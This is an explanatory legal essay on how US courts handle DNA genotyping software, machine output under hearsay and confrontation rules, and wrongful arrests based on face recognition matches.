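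People who argue for access to a program's code usually cite the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner's office developed. The program contained a function that dropped a locus from the calculation if the alleles found there added up to at least 97 per cent of those in any one of four population groups. Neither the published papers nor the validation documents mentioned this function, and the program did not alert the analyst when it dropped a locus. The office released the code only after a court order.

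FST's critics often cite this as a success for code review, but *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) gives a more complicated account. Defence analysts reran a validation sample known as "pen B" on their own copy of FST, got a different ratio from the official one, and traced the difference to the function. In that sample, the function removed three loci with ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33, which together would have multiplied the result by about 2.2, so removing them helped the suspect. More generally, the function tended to lower the ratios of true contributors and raise those of innocent people, though apparently not by much.

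Three of the paper's four authors created STRmix, and they argue against relying on code review by listing 14 faults that emerged in the program after its release. Users or developers found three by noticing odd results, and the other 11 were found by recalculating intermediate steps. Nobody found any of them by reviewing the code or during a court case.

Buckleton and colleagues' best example is EuroForMix, whose code anyone can read. They compared it with STRmix on a laboratory mixture of DNA from four people. For one person who was in the mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of about 6 × 10¹⁹ in favour, and EuroForMix gave about 56 to 1 against. Much of the gap came from one locus, where a human could easily read that person's genotype but EuroForMix gave a ratio of nearly 600,000 to 1 against him. Even after being directed to the right part of the code, they struggled to see the mistake, and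 EuroForMix's developer had to explain it. Correcting it changed the ratios of 718 out of 3,198 non-contributors by more than a thousandfold.

The STRmix figures are weaker evidence about code review than the program's developers suggest, because courts have mostly refused to let outsiders read such programs, leaving them few chances to find faults that way. Still, EuroForMix and another open program, Lab Retriever, show that publishing code doesn't mean anyone will spot its errors. But code review can find errors, as it did with the Alcotest's memory error.

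A defendant would probably find a working copy of the program, the data from her case and the known-source test samples more useful than the code alone. The code becomes important when a test gives a strange result that needs explaining, and courts could order its release then. But some faults appear only under rare conditions that no tester thinks to try, and a defendant could lose because of one.

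### Who ran the tests?

In a 2016 review of forensic methods, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, called probabilistic genotyping promising but wanted validation studies to include researchers with no connection to the developers and no stake in the outcome. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, still found too little public data for outsiders to assess these programs independently. Bove replied that such outside review has never been decisive under *Daubert*, and that peer review and general acceptance were enough.

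Peer review is a poor substitute for independent testing because reviewers judge whether a paper's methods and conclusions make sense, but don't normally rerun the software or choose the samples. Lemieux counted about 120 articles on STRmix, 95 of them by one or more of the program's three principal creators and 17 by none of them.

Laboratories that adopt a program must also run their own study, called an internal validation, to find the limits within which they can use it. Lemieux treated these studies as independent because analysts are employees who gain nothing if the software succeeds. That reasoning underestimates the pressure on a laboratory that has spent money on the software and already reported its results in other cases. Still, the laboratories make their own mixtures from different people's DNA, so they do more than repeat the developer's tests.

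Jin and colleagues examined five of these validation reports against ASB 018, a 2020 standard for testing DNA software. All five could be read as complying with it. But the standard was meant to make laboratories restrict their use of a program where it had performed badly, and none of the reports set a limit on that basis. Jin and colleagues blame the standard's vague instructions to "consider" or "address" an issue, which a laboratory can do with little or no testing. Adams, a co-author, testified against the software in both Anderson's and Caneiro's cases, but anyone can check the finding against public documents. Brann had counted TrueAllele's compliance with the same standard as a reason to admit it.

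New York's highest court was stricter about FST in *People v. Williams* (2020). It criticised lower courts for relying on validation done inside the agency that had built the program, according to Midpage's *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat*. In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a full hearing on fingerprint evidence because a century of acceptance by courts did not prove it reliable, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*. By the same reasoning, prosecutors there can hardly rely on the number of courts that have already admitted DNA software.

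### Do the tests resemble the sample?

A program that is reliable on most mixtures can still be unreliable on the one in the case. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) lists features that affect performance, including the number of contributors, the total amount of DNA, each person's share of it, its condition, and whether any contributors are close relatives. Lemieux cites a study that found false support for 1.35 per cent of non-contributors across all mixtures and 2.76 per cent for four-person mixtures. In the FBI's validation study of STRmix, the rate was 0.1 per cent overall and 1.7 per cent when the analyst assumed one contributor too many.

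Defendants have had some success with this argument. Jin and colleagues report that in *United States v. Johnston* (2025), a federal court in the Eastern District of New York excluded a DNA program's result because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. A federal court in California had done the same in *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), where the mixture probably came from six people. Neither defendant needed to find a bug, because the laboratory's own study showed that the government had no evidence about how the program handled such samples.

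Some experts consider fixed limits wasteful. Michael Coble, a state's witness in the Caneiro case, testified that a rule against using anyone who contributed less than 5 per cent of the DNA throws away valuable information, and that analysts should look at the whole result. But when every limit is a matter of judgement, an analyst who knows that police want an answer has more opportunity to err. NIST's review suggests asking whether the method works well on samples harder than the one in the case. The TrueAllele study with mixtures of up to 10 people would settle this for Anderson only if those mixtures also contained as little DNA as the sample from the gun, in proportions as unequal.

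*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* describes how widely two accepted programs can disagree about a small sample. In one federal criminal case, STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the suspect not having contributed. TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of his having contributed, depending on the reference population. The results differ by a factor of at least 29 million. The paper attributes this to differences in modelling, in the height below which peaks are ignored, and in the estimated share of DNA from each person, and to an ad hoc procedure TrueAllele used at some loci.

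This is only one case, and the five other programs in *Anderson* agreed with TrueAllele. But neither company could have explained the disagreement by citing the quality of its validation studies, since both programs had passed *Daubert* hearings. Running a second program on the same data is inexpensive and tests the result in the actual case. If the two disagree about whether the suspect contributed at all, it is hard to see how the government has shown that either method was reliably applied to that sample. Agreement is weaker evidence, because programs may share assumptions and the same wrong number of contributors.

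*Caneiro* involved most of these arguments. Prosecutors accused Paul Caneiro of murdering his brother, his brother's wife and their two children in 2018, and used STRmix on items including clothing from his home. His experts reviewed the source code of both versions used and found no bugs, and one described the code as "quite good". But Adams had only three days and complained that he could not run the code step by step, and the other reviewer admitted that he was forming a general impression, not looking for bugs.

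A working copy of the program was useful again during the hearing, when a defence lawyer ran STRmix on a sample from which Bode's analyst had excluded one person by eye. The program gave a likelihood ratio of 9,730 in favour of that person having contributed. The analyst was alarmed, then explained that her laboratory had since stopped excluding people at loci where an allele might have dropped out. The ratio was below the level at which Bode reports a match.

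The defence also argued that Bode had not directly tested mixtures of relatives. Lemieux replied that unrelated people share alleles too, and that a study covering 31 laboratories had tested how STRmix handles shared alleles. That reply addresses the concern about overlapping peaks, but the usual likelihood ratio still compares the suspect with an unrelated stranger, and a brother is far more likely than a stranger to match by chance.

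In March 2025, after 12 days of testimony and argument, Lemieux admitted the evidence and left disputes about particular samples to cross-examination. A jury convicted Caneiro of all four murders in February 2026, WABC reported in *NJ man found guilty in killing brother's family in Colts Neck* (2026). Murdoch's *Paul Caneiro gets four consecutive life sentences with no parole* (2026) reports his sentencing that May. News 12 reported that scientists told the jury they had found the children's DNA in a pile of partly burned clothes in his basement. For a pair of jeans from his home, state police analysts had reached the same result as STRmix without the software. We can therefore infer little from the verdict about what jurors would do with a ratio that no human could check.

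## Can a defendant cross-examine a machine?

If a human expert gave a jury a figure that nobody else could check, the defence could at least question her under oath about how she reached it. US law protects that opportunity in two ways. The Confrontation Clause of the Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors cannot use a "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence in a prosecution, unless its author testifies or is unavailable and has already faced cross-examination by the defence. The rule against hearsay, which also applies in civil cases, generally bars a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true. For example, a neighbour can't repeat her sister's account of seeing the defendant break the window, so the sister has to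 testify herself. The rule has many exceptions, including one for routine business records.

The hearsay rule and the Confrontation Clause address the risk that people lie, forget, misperceive or express themselves badly, which an oath and cross-examination help jurors notice. US courts hold that neither rule covers a machine's output.

### Why a map pin is not hearsay

*Machine Testimony* (2017), by the law professor Andrea Roth, begins with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom prosecutors charged with illegally re-entering the United States after a deportation. He admitted that officers had arrested him near the border, but said he was still in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions. An officer had read her coordinates from a GPS device and typed them into Google Earth, which put a labelled pin north of the border. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed in *United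 States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) that the pin was an assertion, and that it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it. Because the program had placed it, prosecutors only had to authenticate it, by showing that it was what they claimed, or ask the judge to accept the program's accuracy as beyond dispute.

Federal hearsay rules define a statement as something a person expresses, so they generally don't cover a machine's output. Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* reports that California's rule likewise requires the declarant, meaning whoever made the statement, to be human. Welton (2024) found in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* that courts almost universally deny defendants a Confrontation Clause right to confront machine-generated evidence, except where it also contains a human operator's testimonial statements.

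Authentication does not test accuracy, though the courts have a point that a program cannot take an oath or show nervousness under questioning. A genuine Google Earth printout could show the pin in the wrong place because the officer mistyped a digit, the GPS reading was off, or the map image was misaligned. Cross-examining the officer might expose the first error but probably not the other two. Roth calls such risks "black box dangers," meaning that a machine's output can be false by design, too vague to interpret correctly, or based on a faulty analysis.

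### Which human has to appear?

Defendants have done better when a person wrote the report. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used laboratory certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant had a right to cross-examine the analysts who wrote them. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the state called an analyst who had not tested the defendant's blood. One argument for allowing this was that the instrument was the "true accuser" and the absent analyst had merely copied down its number. The justices rejected the substitute because the absent analyst had also certified that the sample arrived intact, that he tested the right one, and that he followed the protocol.

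In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an expert who testified from an absent analyst's work. Elizabeth Rast had tested drugs seized from Jason Smith and then left the laboratory. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, read her notes and report, described her tests to the jury and gave what the state called his independent opinion. The Court held that when an expert conveys an absent analyst's statements to the jury, and those statements support his opinion only if true, they are being used as evidence that they are true. If they are also testimonial, the defendant has a right to cross-examine the person who made them. The justices did not decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial.

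In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court left unclear whether an expert may rely on an absent colleague's work without describing it to the jury. A 2026 memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, counted 88 decisions citing *Smith* in six months and found an active split among them. Appeals courts in Massachusetts and Washington have treated reliance itself as a violation of the defendant's right to confront witnesses. In *Davis v. State* (2025), a Texas court allowed an analyst to report blood results although he had done none of the laboratory work, because the jury never heard his colleagues' notes. The memo proposes adding a warning to the federal rule on experts' sources but takes no side in the split.

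The stricter view seems right, because an expert who silently relies on a colleague's notes depends on the notes being accurate just as much as one who reads them aloud, and the defence has even less chance to find a mistake in them.

### Where does the human statement end?

In *State v. Robinson* (2026), a North Carolina appeals court let an expert interpret drug tests that other chemists had run, reasoning that the instrument's output was not a person's statement. The memo for the Advisory Committee accepts that general point but objects that a reviewing expert still has to trust what the chemists reported about handling the samples and running the tests.

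A court could separate human statements from machine output by listing the facts on which a result depends and asking who or what supplied each one. In a blood-alcohol test, a technician vouches that the tube holds the defendant's blood, and the instrument measures the concentration. With DNA software, the analyst enters the number of contributors, and the program infers the genotypes. The defendant has a right to question the technician and the analyst, but there are fewer people to question as laboratories automate more steps.

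Sometimes there is no human witness to cross-examine. Gless, in *AI Based Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describes a Swiss driver accused of causing an injury while too drowsy to drive, based on data from his own car, which monitored his steering and eyelids. Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, imagines a laboratory where robots collect and test the DNA, an AI system declares a match and a language model writes the report. He argues that if police replace analysts with machines in a way that defeats the right to confront the analysts, courts should treat the output as testimonial, because otherwise a state could avoid *Melendez-Diaz* by automating its laboratories.

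### Is the program or its developer the accuser?

New York's highest court faced this question in *People v. Wakefield*. In 2010 someone strangled a man in his home with a guitar amplifier cord. The state laboratory could not calculate a figure for the DNA on the cord, but TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 5.88 billion in favour of John Wakefield having contributed. (The court's opinion describes this as how much more probable it was that he was a contributor, which confuses the two probabilities in the same way as the prosecutor's fallacy.)

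Wakefield argued that the source code was the real witness and that Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's creator, was only its surrogate. The trial judge asked how anyone could cross-examine a computer program. Wakefield's lawyer replied that his experts would read the code and he would then question Perlin about it. This was a sensible plan, but the judge refused to order the code disclosed, and a jury convicted Wakefield of murder.

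Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, agreed that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. She found that the code was not testimonial, because programmers wrote it long before the case and it contained no accusation, and that a lawyer could not cross-examine it. An analyst had set the program's parameters. The laboratory's analyst had testified, as had Perlin, whom the lower court had called the "true accuser".

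Judge Jenny Rivera disagreed about the human role. She quoted Perlin's testimony that "the computer does the work, we don't", and concluded that the person running TrueAllele was an analyst "in name only". She thought Wakefield could question Perlin effectively only if he had the code. But she voted to uphold the conviction because three witnesses had testified that Wakefield admitted the killing and the other evidence was overwhelming.

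Perlin was an unusual accuser because he could not have linked Wakefield to the cord without running the program, but he was still probably the best human witness available. When a local laboratory runs the software itself, the defendant is likely to face an analyst who learned to use the program but did not design it. Perlin told the court that the main barrier to adopting his method was educating analysts well enough to testify about it. *Wakefield* therefore gives defendants in ordinary cases less protection than it gave Wakefield. The lower court had been more cautious, saying that an AI system might be a declarant in another case, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2019).

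### Questioning a program by rerunning it

Roth argues that a machine can sometimes be a "witness" under the Constitution, and that confrontation should then mean a real chance to discredit its output. She would let the defence enter its own assumptions into the program and run it before trial, much as a lawyer puts hypotheticals to an expert. Prosecutors would have to disclose earlier runs, just as they must hand over a witness's earlier statements, and the defence could show the jury any runs that conflict with the reported result.

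The settings described in *Wakefield* show how this could work. TrueAllele's operator can assume another contributor, run more cycles of the simulation, or allow for degraded DNA. A defence lawyer could turn familiar questions into reruns:

| Question for a human expert | Equivalent rerun | Result that would help the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Would you reach the same view if you looked again? | Same data and settings, several times | Ratios that vary widely |
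| What if four people touched the gun, not three? | One more contributor | A much lower ratio |
| Did you allow for the sample's poor condition? | Degradation setting switched on | A much lower ratio |
| Have you ever implicated someone who wasn't there? | Profiles of people who cannot have contributed, such as laboratory staff | A high ratio for one of them |

Suppose the analyst reports a likelihood ratio of 5,000 assuming three people contributed DNA, and a rerun assuming four gives 40. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect left DNA at 1 to 1,000, the probability that he did is about 83 per cent with the first ratio and about 4 per cent with the second. The rerun cannot settle how many people touched the gun, but it shows how much the result depends on the analyst's decision to assume three, and the defence can cross-examine the analyst about that decision.

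Earlier runs matter because an analyst could try several settings and report the most incriminating result. But Roth notes that at least two federal appeals courts have held that computer output is not a "statement" under the law on disclosing witnesses' earlier statements, so her proposal probably needs new legislation. The proposal also depends on vendors keeping old versions of their software, and Perlin testified that his team had "made no effort to preserve" earlier versions of TrueAllele.

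Coleman objects that no amount of access to a machine satisfies the defendant's interest in facing a human accuser. He would exclude testimonial machine output unless prosecutors called a "proximate witness", whom judges would assess by their involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility. Roth's article has a good counterargument: a person who merely repeats a machine's result can create "a veneer of scrutiny" while nobody examines the machine. But Coleman is right that somebody should have to answer in public for an accusation, which rerunning the machine can't achieve. Courts could require both a witness and access to the machine, an option Coleman mentions. The expense would be easy to justify in a murder trial but much harder to justify in thousands of drunk-driving cases.

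### Rights over the process

Edward Cheng and Alex Nunn argue in *Beyond the Witness* (2019) that evidence law concentrates too much on witnesses when much modern evidence comes from standardised processes. For such evidence, they would replace cross-examination with rights to examine the process. The withheld worksheets in Massachusetts support their argument, because a scientist who had certified hundreds of breath machines might remember little about any one of them. Welton makes similar suggestions, including source code, broader disclosure and access to the machine, though he also lists expanded live testimony.

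Process rights seem much more useful for preparing to question people than for replacing that questioning. In *Crawford*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the Constitution requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination. Judges can't let a laboratory's records replace cross-examination on a technician's testimonial statements. Documents can also be incomplete. The New Jersey defendants learned of the Alcotest's fuel-cell adjustment only from the programmer's testimony.

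### Treating AI statements as hearsay

These proposals work best when an expert presents the result, because the prosecution must then show that the expert's methods are reliable. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, is concerned with witnesses who are not experts. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. If an informant had told the officer this, repeating it would be hearsay, but no evidence rule squarely bars him from repeating a chatbot's conclusion. A judge could exclude it as more prejudicial than useful, but would not have to. Proposed federal Rule 707 would have applied the expert standard to machine output, but it did not survive public comment. Bellin would now extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI.

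The officer's testimony would then be inadmissible unless the prosecutor found an exception. Some existing exceptions would apply sensibly to AI evidence. A bank's automated log might qualify as a business record, while a report that a detective requested for a prosecution would not. Other exceptions make no sense for software, such as the one for excited utterances, which assumes that a shocked person has no time to invent a lie.

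In 2017, Roth argued against a hearsay-style rule for machines. She thought that any definition of risky machines would catch some reliable ones and miss some unreliable ones, and pointed out that Google Earth is complex and opaque but fairly accurate. Bellin's version partly answers this objection because it would not exclude everything it covered, but courts would still have to decide whether a map program or a simple fraud filter counts as AI. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* also lists absent hearsay declarants among the sources that courts already scrutinise too little. An AI statement that fitted an exception could reach the jury with no more testing than those declarants' statements receive.

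Still, Bellin's rule works well in the officer's case. Suppose he typed in a summary of the case and three suspects, and the chatbot named the second. The defence could rerun the prompt with the suspects in a different order, with their names swapped, or without the sentence about the second man's criminal record. If the answer changed, the jury would have good reason to ignore it. But the defence would need the exact prompt and the same version of the model, which the officer may not have kept. The defence could also ask the chatbot for its reasons, though its explanation may not be faithful. Even if every rerun named the same man, the chatbot would have drawn its conclusion from the officer's own summary, so a jury that gave weight to both the underlying evidence and the chatbot's conclusion would be counting the same evidence twice.

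## Is a face match enough for an arrest?

Police who act on a face match usually arrest someone long before the reliability hearings, disclosure and cross-examination that protect people heading for trial. The legal test for an arrest is probable cause, and a judge deciding whether to sign a warrant normally relies on one officer's written application, without hearing from the suspect. Common Dreams reported in 2026 that police had wrongly arrested at least 15 people in the United States because of incorrect face recognition results. The American Civil Liberties Union represents some of them, and its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* names ten states where such arrests have happened. The real number is probably higher, because police don't always reveal that a face search led them to a suspect.

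### How a face search works

In February 2023 a Detroit police analyst used a still from a petrol station's security camera to search for a woman suspected of helping with a carjacking. The search produced 73 candidates, and the analyst chose Porcha Woodruff, who had nothing to do with the crime. Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the case in her *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

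A search like this is called one-to-many, because the software compares one face with a whole gallery of photographs, often booking or driving licence pictures. It first finds the face in the image and passes it through a neural network, which converts it into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. The software then scores the template against every template in the gallery. A common score for two templates *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

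score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists are identical and close to 0 if the network finds no resemblance. The software then sorts the gallery by score and returns the highest-scoring photos.

An operator can set a threshold, the minimum score a candidate must reach for the software to return them. Investigators who want leads often set a low threshold or none, so the search returns candidates even if the culprit is not in the gallery. Levy pointed out that if Detroit's database held only Michigan arrest photographs, as the ACLU alleged, and the real suspect had never been arrested there, the search could not have found her and all 73 candidates would have been wrong.

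In an invented example, police run 100 searches. The culprit is in the gallery in 50 of them, and the software ranks the culprit first in 40 of those. If every search returns a top candidate, that candidate is the culprit 40 per cent of the time. Suppose a minimum similarity score keeps 32 of the 40 right candidates and only 6 of the 60 wrong ones. Police then get 38 names, 84 per cent of them right, but lose eight good leads. If the culprit were in the gallery in only 20 of the 100 searches, the same software without a minimum score would be right 16 per cent of the time. An officer who doesn't know how likely the culprit is to be in the gallery therefore can't work out how likely a top candidate is to be the culprit.

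A similarity score shows how alike two face templates are on a scale the vendor chose. It is not the probability that they belong to the same person, and a lookalike can score higher than a bad photograph of the culprit. In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon at his home in Florida, accusing him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that the search had returned a "93 percent match", which does not mean there was a 93 per cent chance that the match was correct. An officer who reads such a score as the chance of guilt makes a different mistake from the prosecutor's fallacy, which starts from a real probability.

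### How often searches are wrong

The best face recognition software is very accurate on good photographs. In 2018 NIST reported that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2 per cent of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4 per cent in 2014, and results have improved since. But that figure measures how often the software misses someone who is in the database. Wrongful arrests based on face matches involve the opposite error, in which the software matches a photograph to the wrong person.

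NIST also ranks software using a threshold, set so that only three in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery return a false match. It then measures how often the software misses people who are in the gallery. This is much closer to what an innocent person needs to know, but police benefit only if they set a similarly strict threshold. Without any threshold, every search for a culprit who is not in the gallery returns a false match, however good the software is.

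The test images are also better than most images police use as evidence. NIST relies largely on booking, visa and border photographs, for which people face the camera at close range. The image in Woodruff's case was a screenshot from security video that was not high-definition, and the suspect's hat covered her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Error rates from posed portraits are a poor guide to accuracy on an image like that, so police who cite an error rate should cite one from images of similar quality.

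Most of the people in the known wrongful arrests are Black. A 2019 NIST study found that many algorithms had false positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for some demographic groups than for others when comparing pairs of photographs. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups in the latest tests. Even unbiased software could harm Black people more often if it searched booking photographs, because a group that police arrest more often has more faces in the gallery that could be falsely matched.

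### From candidate to warrant

Detectives usually show the candidate's photograph to a witness next. The day after the Detroit search, the carjacking victim picked Woodruff from a line-up of six photographs. He said he had spent several hours with the woman before the robbery. Woodruff's picture was a 2015 booking photograph. The Notre Dame experiment with lookalikes suggests that a witness's choice is weaker evidence when software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit. The ACLU (2024) went further in a brief in Woodruff's case, calling an identification that rests only on a face search inherently suggestive.

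Detroit police had made a weaker version of this mistake in 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. The security contractor who picked him from a line-up had seen the thief only on video. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), officers later admitted that the computer had been wrong.

Police could have checked the match in Woodruff's case without relying on anyone's view of a face. On the day of the search, they arrested a man driving the stolen car. They showed him a picture of the suspect, and he called her Trinidad and said he was friends with her on Facebook. Instead of checking the match this way, the officer in charge, LaShauntia Oliver, applied for a warrant the day after the line-up. A supervisor, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.

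Officers arrested Woodruff on February 16. Oliver saw at once that she had the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Oliver testified that she could not simply disregard the warrant. She told the magistrate about the mistake, but the magistrate still set a $100,000 personal bond and two further court dates. Woodruff went to hospital with contractions after her release that evening. Two days after the arrest, Oliver applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records and did not mention the pregnancy. She later testified that she had kept the phone on the day of the arrest because she wanted to "clear her even more". Prosecutors had the burden of proof throughout, yet Woodruff was waiting for the police to clear her even though the investigating officer believed she was innocent. The court dismissed the charges on March 7.

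A private company can also run the search. The ACLU (2026) wrote to officials in Montgomery County, Maryland, about Kimberlee Williams. In 2020, a bank's investigator had named her to county police as an impostor. His memo said that an alert had suggested her "using facial recognition software" and that someone had then compared her arrest photographs with the bank's stills. That comparison only checked again, by eye, whether the faces matched, so it was not independent evidence. A detective who receives such a memo may not know which program ran the search, how many candidates it returned or who else was on the list.

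### What the judge doesn't hear

A person arrested under a warrant bears the burden of proof if she sues. A warrant that looks valid generally protects the officer completely. To overcome that protection in the federal courts that cover Michigan and Kentucky, she must show that the officer more likely than not lied or left something out of the warrant application, either deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The lie or omission must also have mattered, which the court decides by correcting the application and asking whether it would still have amounted to probable cause.

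Woodruff pointed to three omissions: the age of the photograph, her pregnancy, and a tattoo on her right arm that the suspect did not appear to have. Levy rejected all three. There was no evidence that Oliver knew the photograph was old or that Woodruff was pregnant. Oliver had seen the criminal record that listed the tattoo, but Levy thought the tattoo might have been small, faded or out of sight, and that omitting it was negligent at most. Woodruff also argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy replied that a court judges a warrant by what is in the application, and that Woodruff had cited no law requiring an officer who knows of no evidence of innocence to look further.

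An officer has a reason not to check a suspect's height, whereabouts and recent photographs before applying for a warrant, because the officer would have to report anything that didn't fit. These checks are often easy. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) cites the arrest of Trevis Williams in New York for a crime committed by a man eight inches shorter, 12 miles from where Williams was at the time. Nijeer Parks spent 11 days in jail for crimes committed while he was 30 miles away.

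Dillon's case will test what happens when the officer did have contrary evidence. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the application for his arrest omitted the poor quality of the image, a check of licence-plate cameras, the distance to his home, his denial, and differences between his features and the suspect's. It also alleges that the investigating officer treated one name on a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification. No court has ruled on those claims. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search, had already said publicly that if an officer offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office" (quoted in News From The States).

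Police sometimes leave the face search itself out of a warrant application. After a killing in Cleveland in February 2024, police sent shop video of a man who resembled the suspect to a state intelligence group. The group searched for his face with Clearview AI, which uses a gallery of photographs collected from the internet. The ACLU of Ohio says that police hid their reliance on the result when they applied for a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home. The trial judge suppressed the evidence, and prosecutors appealed. The NACDL, a criminal defence lawyers' association, argued jointly with the ACLU that the judge was right because the detective had obtained the warrant by making false statements, either deliberately or recklessly. Suppression helps a defendant while the case is still open, whereas Woodruff could only ask for damages afterwards.

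### Woodruff and Osorio

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit has got further than Woodruff's did. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He says in his complaint that the department's own policy treats a face match only as a lead.

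In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech, he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. He also refused, at that stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects US officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

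The two cases differ in several ways that matter:

- Woodruff's accuser included a person. The victim had spent hours with the suspect and picked Woodruff out, while Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied on the match alone.
- Woodruff's lawyers did not argue that the face search had spoiled the line-up. The ACLU did, in its brief, but they told Levy that they were not adopting the point, so she declined to decide it. She called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" and the ACLU's arguments compelling.
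- Levy ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and Woodruff needed enough of it for a reasonable jury to find in her favour. Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true.

Levy held that Woodruff had not shown what was wrong with the application as written, which is different from holding that a face match plus a line-up is enough for an arrest. Woodruff's burden would be hard for anyone to meet, because the court record contained no evidence of how the analyst had narrowed 73 candidates to one, and the analyst's employer was the party best placed to know.

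The judges do seem to disagree on immunity. Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had immunity even if the face search had undermined the warrant, because nobody had cited an earlier case similar enough to warn her. Meredith let the claim proceed although there was no established line of face recognition cases to rely on. The most likely way to reconcile the rulings is through the long-settled rule that an officer may not mislead a judge who is deciding on a warrant, whatever software the officer used. Neither ruling binds the other judge, but the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers both Michigan and Kentucky, could settle the question. Kilmer may be able to appeal on immunity before any trial.

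Requiring corroboration for a face match, as Meredith's rule does, takes little effort and would have prevented several of these arrests. A phone call to an employer or a look at bank records may show whether the match is the right person. The rule may look too strict as software improves, since a single credible eyewitness can generally supply probable cause, eyewitnesses are often wrong, and a strong match from a clear photograph could well be better evidence than a stranger's memory. But an eyewitness saw the crime, while a face search only finds the person in a gallery who looks most like the culprit, and police seldom know whether the culprit is in the gallery.

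### What counts as corroboration?

Several US states have written a version of Meredith's rule into law. Washington, Colorado and Alabama forbid police to use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. Under these laws, a match may be enough for an arrest if a witness then picks the same person from a line-up, because the match is no longer the sole basis. Detroit police could have complied with all three laws and still arrested Woodruff. Maryland's 2024 law is stricter because it requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. A defence lawyer there could argue that a line-up built around the software's candidate isn't independent evidence.

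Detroit now has the clearest answer. Robert Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or go straight from a search to a line-up without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city agreed to train officers on the technology's weaknesses and to review every case since 2017 in which it had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. Levy noted that Detroit's policy bars officers from seeking a warrant on a face recognition lead and a line-up identification alone. Had that rule been in place when Woodruff was arrested, police would have had to look for the carjacker's Facebook friend.

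Virginia instead bars officers from using a face match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, although a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence. The rule stops a judge from giving a match too much weight. But a judge who reads about a confident eyewitness may never learn that software had first selected the face the witness identified, so the judge may lack the full account that Meredith called for. A better rule would require the officer to disclose the search and forbid the judge to count the match toward probable cause.

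A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. According to Dillon's lawsuit, at least 20 other jurisdictions, including Vermont, Minneapolis and San Francisco, have stopped police from using the technology altogether. A ban prevents arrests based on wrong matches, but it also deprives police of correct leads.

### What the defence can find out

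Prosecutors rarely show a jury a face match. They call the witness who picked the defendant from the line-up, so the rules on expert evidence never apply to the software that matched his face. A defendant who wants to argue that the match led the witness to pick the wrong person has to learn about the search some other way.

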